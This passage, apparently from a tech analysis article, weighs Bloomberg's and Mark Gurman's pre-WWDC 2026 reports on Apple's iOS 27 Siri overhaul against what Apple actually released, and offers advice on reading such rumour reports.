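Gurman forecast that Siri would generate images. *Siri’s Make-or-Break Moment at WWDC 2026*, a podcast episode from early June, just before the conference, still included that prediction in a summary of what to expect. Apple instead presents image creation as part of Image Playground.

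There is little evidence on citations. A caption in iGeeksBlog's *New report show Images of Apple's iOS 27 Siri overhaul* describes an illustration of the Siri app with links to sources. But the illustration came from Bloomberg's own coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation of Bloomberg's claim.

### How Bloomberg revised its account

The first big revision came three weeks after the Campos article, when Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that the features planned for iOS 26.4 might be delayed. It said the testing problems had arisen in "recent weeks", so the January forecast was probably a fair account of a plan that then failed.

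On 24 March Bloomberg added much more detail about the design. Apple was testing a Siri that appeared in the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped area at the top of newer iPhone screens, with the words "Search or Ask". Users could send selected text to Siri from a menu, and a "Write with Siri" button would appear above the keyboard. *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app, new look* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article, also predicted that Apple was "unlikely to characterise its new technology as a chatbot".

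Most of this proved accurate. Apple used the name "Write with Siri" for its writing feature, and Craig Federighi did avoid calling the product a separate chatbot. Bloomberg had also reported that the Siri app would show old conversations as a list or a grid, and Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* describes a button for switching between the two.

Bloomberg's reports also became more definite as June approached. In March, Bloomberg described the Dynamic Island design as one of several Apple was testing. By April, according to MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026), Gurman said that iOS 27 would include the new interface and that the Siri app would come preinstalled.

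### The images of 28 May

Eleven days before WWDC, Bloomberg published drawings of the new Siri. The headline of MacRumors' *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature Shown* (2026) called them "leaked images". Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) explains that its staff made them from information they had viewed and from what unnamed people told them. Bloomberg also warned that Apple often tests several designs and that the final one could differ.

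The drawings and accompanying article were largely accurate about the product. They correctly showed the swipe from the top centre, answers that expand into a conversation, and a Siri mode in the Camera app. They also included tools for changing a photo's perspective and extending its edges, and a way to create automated tasks by describing them, all of which proved right.

Bloomberg even reported that people would open their notifications from the top left. This minor detail would have been hard to guess, which suggests that Bloomberg's sources had seen the software or a detailed description of it.

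By then Bloomberg had also become more cautious about one of its January examples, editing photos by voice or text. *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri overhaul and AI features previewed in new images* (2026), the full article as carried by The Star, says Apple was still testing these edits, such as cropping and colour changes, and might leave them out of the first version of iOS 27. Apple's release notes list other new tools for Photos but not these edits.

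Some late forecasts were wrong. Gurman (2026), in *Apple Plans Customizable Camera for Pros, Siri Design Changes in iOS 27*, reported that people would be able to choose and arrange the Camera app's controls. Tom's Guide's *7 things the leaks got wrong about Apple’s WWDC 2026 keynote* notes that Apple didn't show this feature. It isn't in the September release notes either, though those notes may not list every feature.

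Tom's Guide also counts as wrong the forecast that people would be able to connect Siri to chatbots other than ChatGPT. Bloomberg had reported that Apple was testing this with Gemini and Claude, but the page about outside chatbots in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* covers only ChatGPT. Bloomberg may have been right that Apple was testing the feature but too early in predicting its release.

### The Siri app

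In January, Gurman reported that Apple was testing the chatbot as a Siri app but "doesn't plan to offer that version to customers". Nine weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Apple was testing a dedicated Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, without mentioning that it had reported the opposite in January.

MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026) pointed this out and said Apple's plans had probably changed. One reader considered that explanation but chose another, that "Gurman was wrong. Again".

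Apple probably changed its plan. Federighi said the company went "back and forth" before settling on an app, which is consistent with building one for testing and later deciding to release it. But he gave no dates, so Apple may already have been leaning towards an app by 21 January without Gurman's sources knowing.

Bloomberg's March article didn't explain the reversal, so readers can't tell whether the same sources had learned of a new decision or better-informed sources had corrected them.

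### Google's chips

Bloomberg reported in January that Apple and Google were discussing whether to host the chatbot on Google servers with TPU chips. In June, Apple named Nvidia graphics chips in Google Cloud instead, and Nvidia said they were from its Blackwell generation.

Apple's choice doesn't strictly contradict Gurman's report, because two companies can discuss one chip and then use another. Apple's privacy design relies on Nvidia's Confidential Computing, so security may have influenced the decision. Gurman's sources may also have confused training the models with running Siri, since Apple did use TPUs for training. Bloomberg's long articles of 24 March and 28 May didn't return to the subject, and Apple hasn't said whether it ever considered TPUs for running Siri.

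### What remains unconfirmed

According to Bloomberg, Apple's staff called iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 "Rave" and macOS 27 "Fizz". Apple markets macOS 27 as macOS Golden Gate. Bloomberg gave the chatbot's code name as "Campos" in January and "Campo" in March. One may be a mistake, or Apple's staff may have used both.

The parameter count matters more, because people use it to compare Apple's models with those of other companies. But nobody outside the companies involved can confirm the figure of 1.2 trillion. The price of about $1 billion a year is also unconfirmed.

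Bloomberg's accuracy on other points makes these claims somewhat more believable. But someone who had seen the new Siri could describe its buttons accurately without knowing how large the model was or what Apple paid for it, and Bloomberg doesn't identify who supplied which detail.

### How to read such reports

Gurman's two clear misses both concerned what Apple would release and when, and he stated both without hedging. He was more reliable about what Apple was building. This makes sense, because engineers can describe software that already exists, but executives can change a release plan until they announce it.

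When Gurman reports that Apple is "considering" something, almost any outcome is consistent with the report, so the outcome says little about his accuracy. Many outlets that repeat his reports drop qualifiers like this, so it is worth checking the original, or a full reprint, before deciding that he got something wrong.

A report's date also affects its accuracy. By late May, Bloomberg correctly described individual gestures, but it still expected camera controls that Apple did not show 11 days later. Even a report from days before an announcement can describe features Apple is testing but won't release.

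The same caution applies to the date that Bloomberg gave in November for Apple's own agent, the end of 2027 at the earliest.
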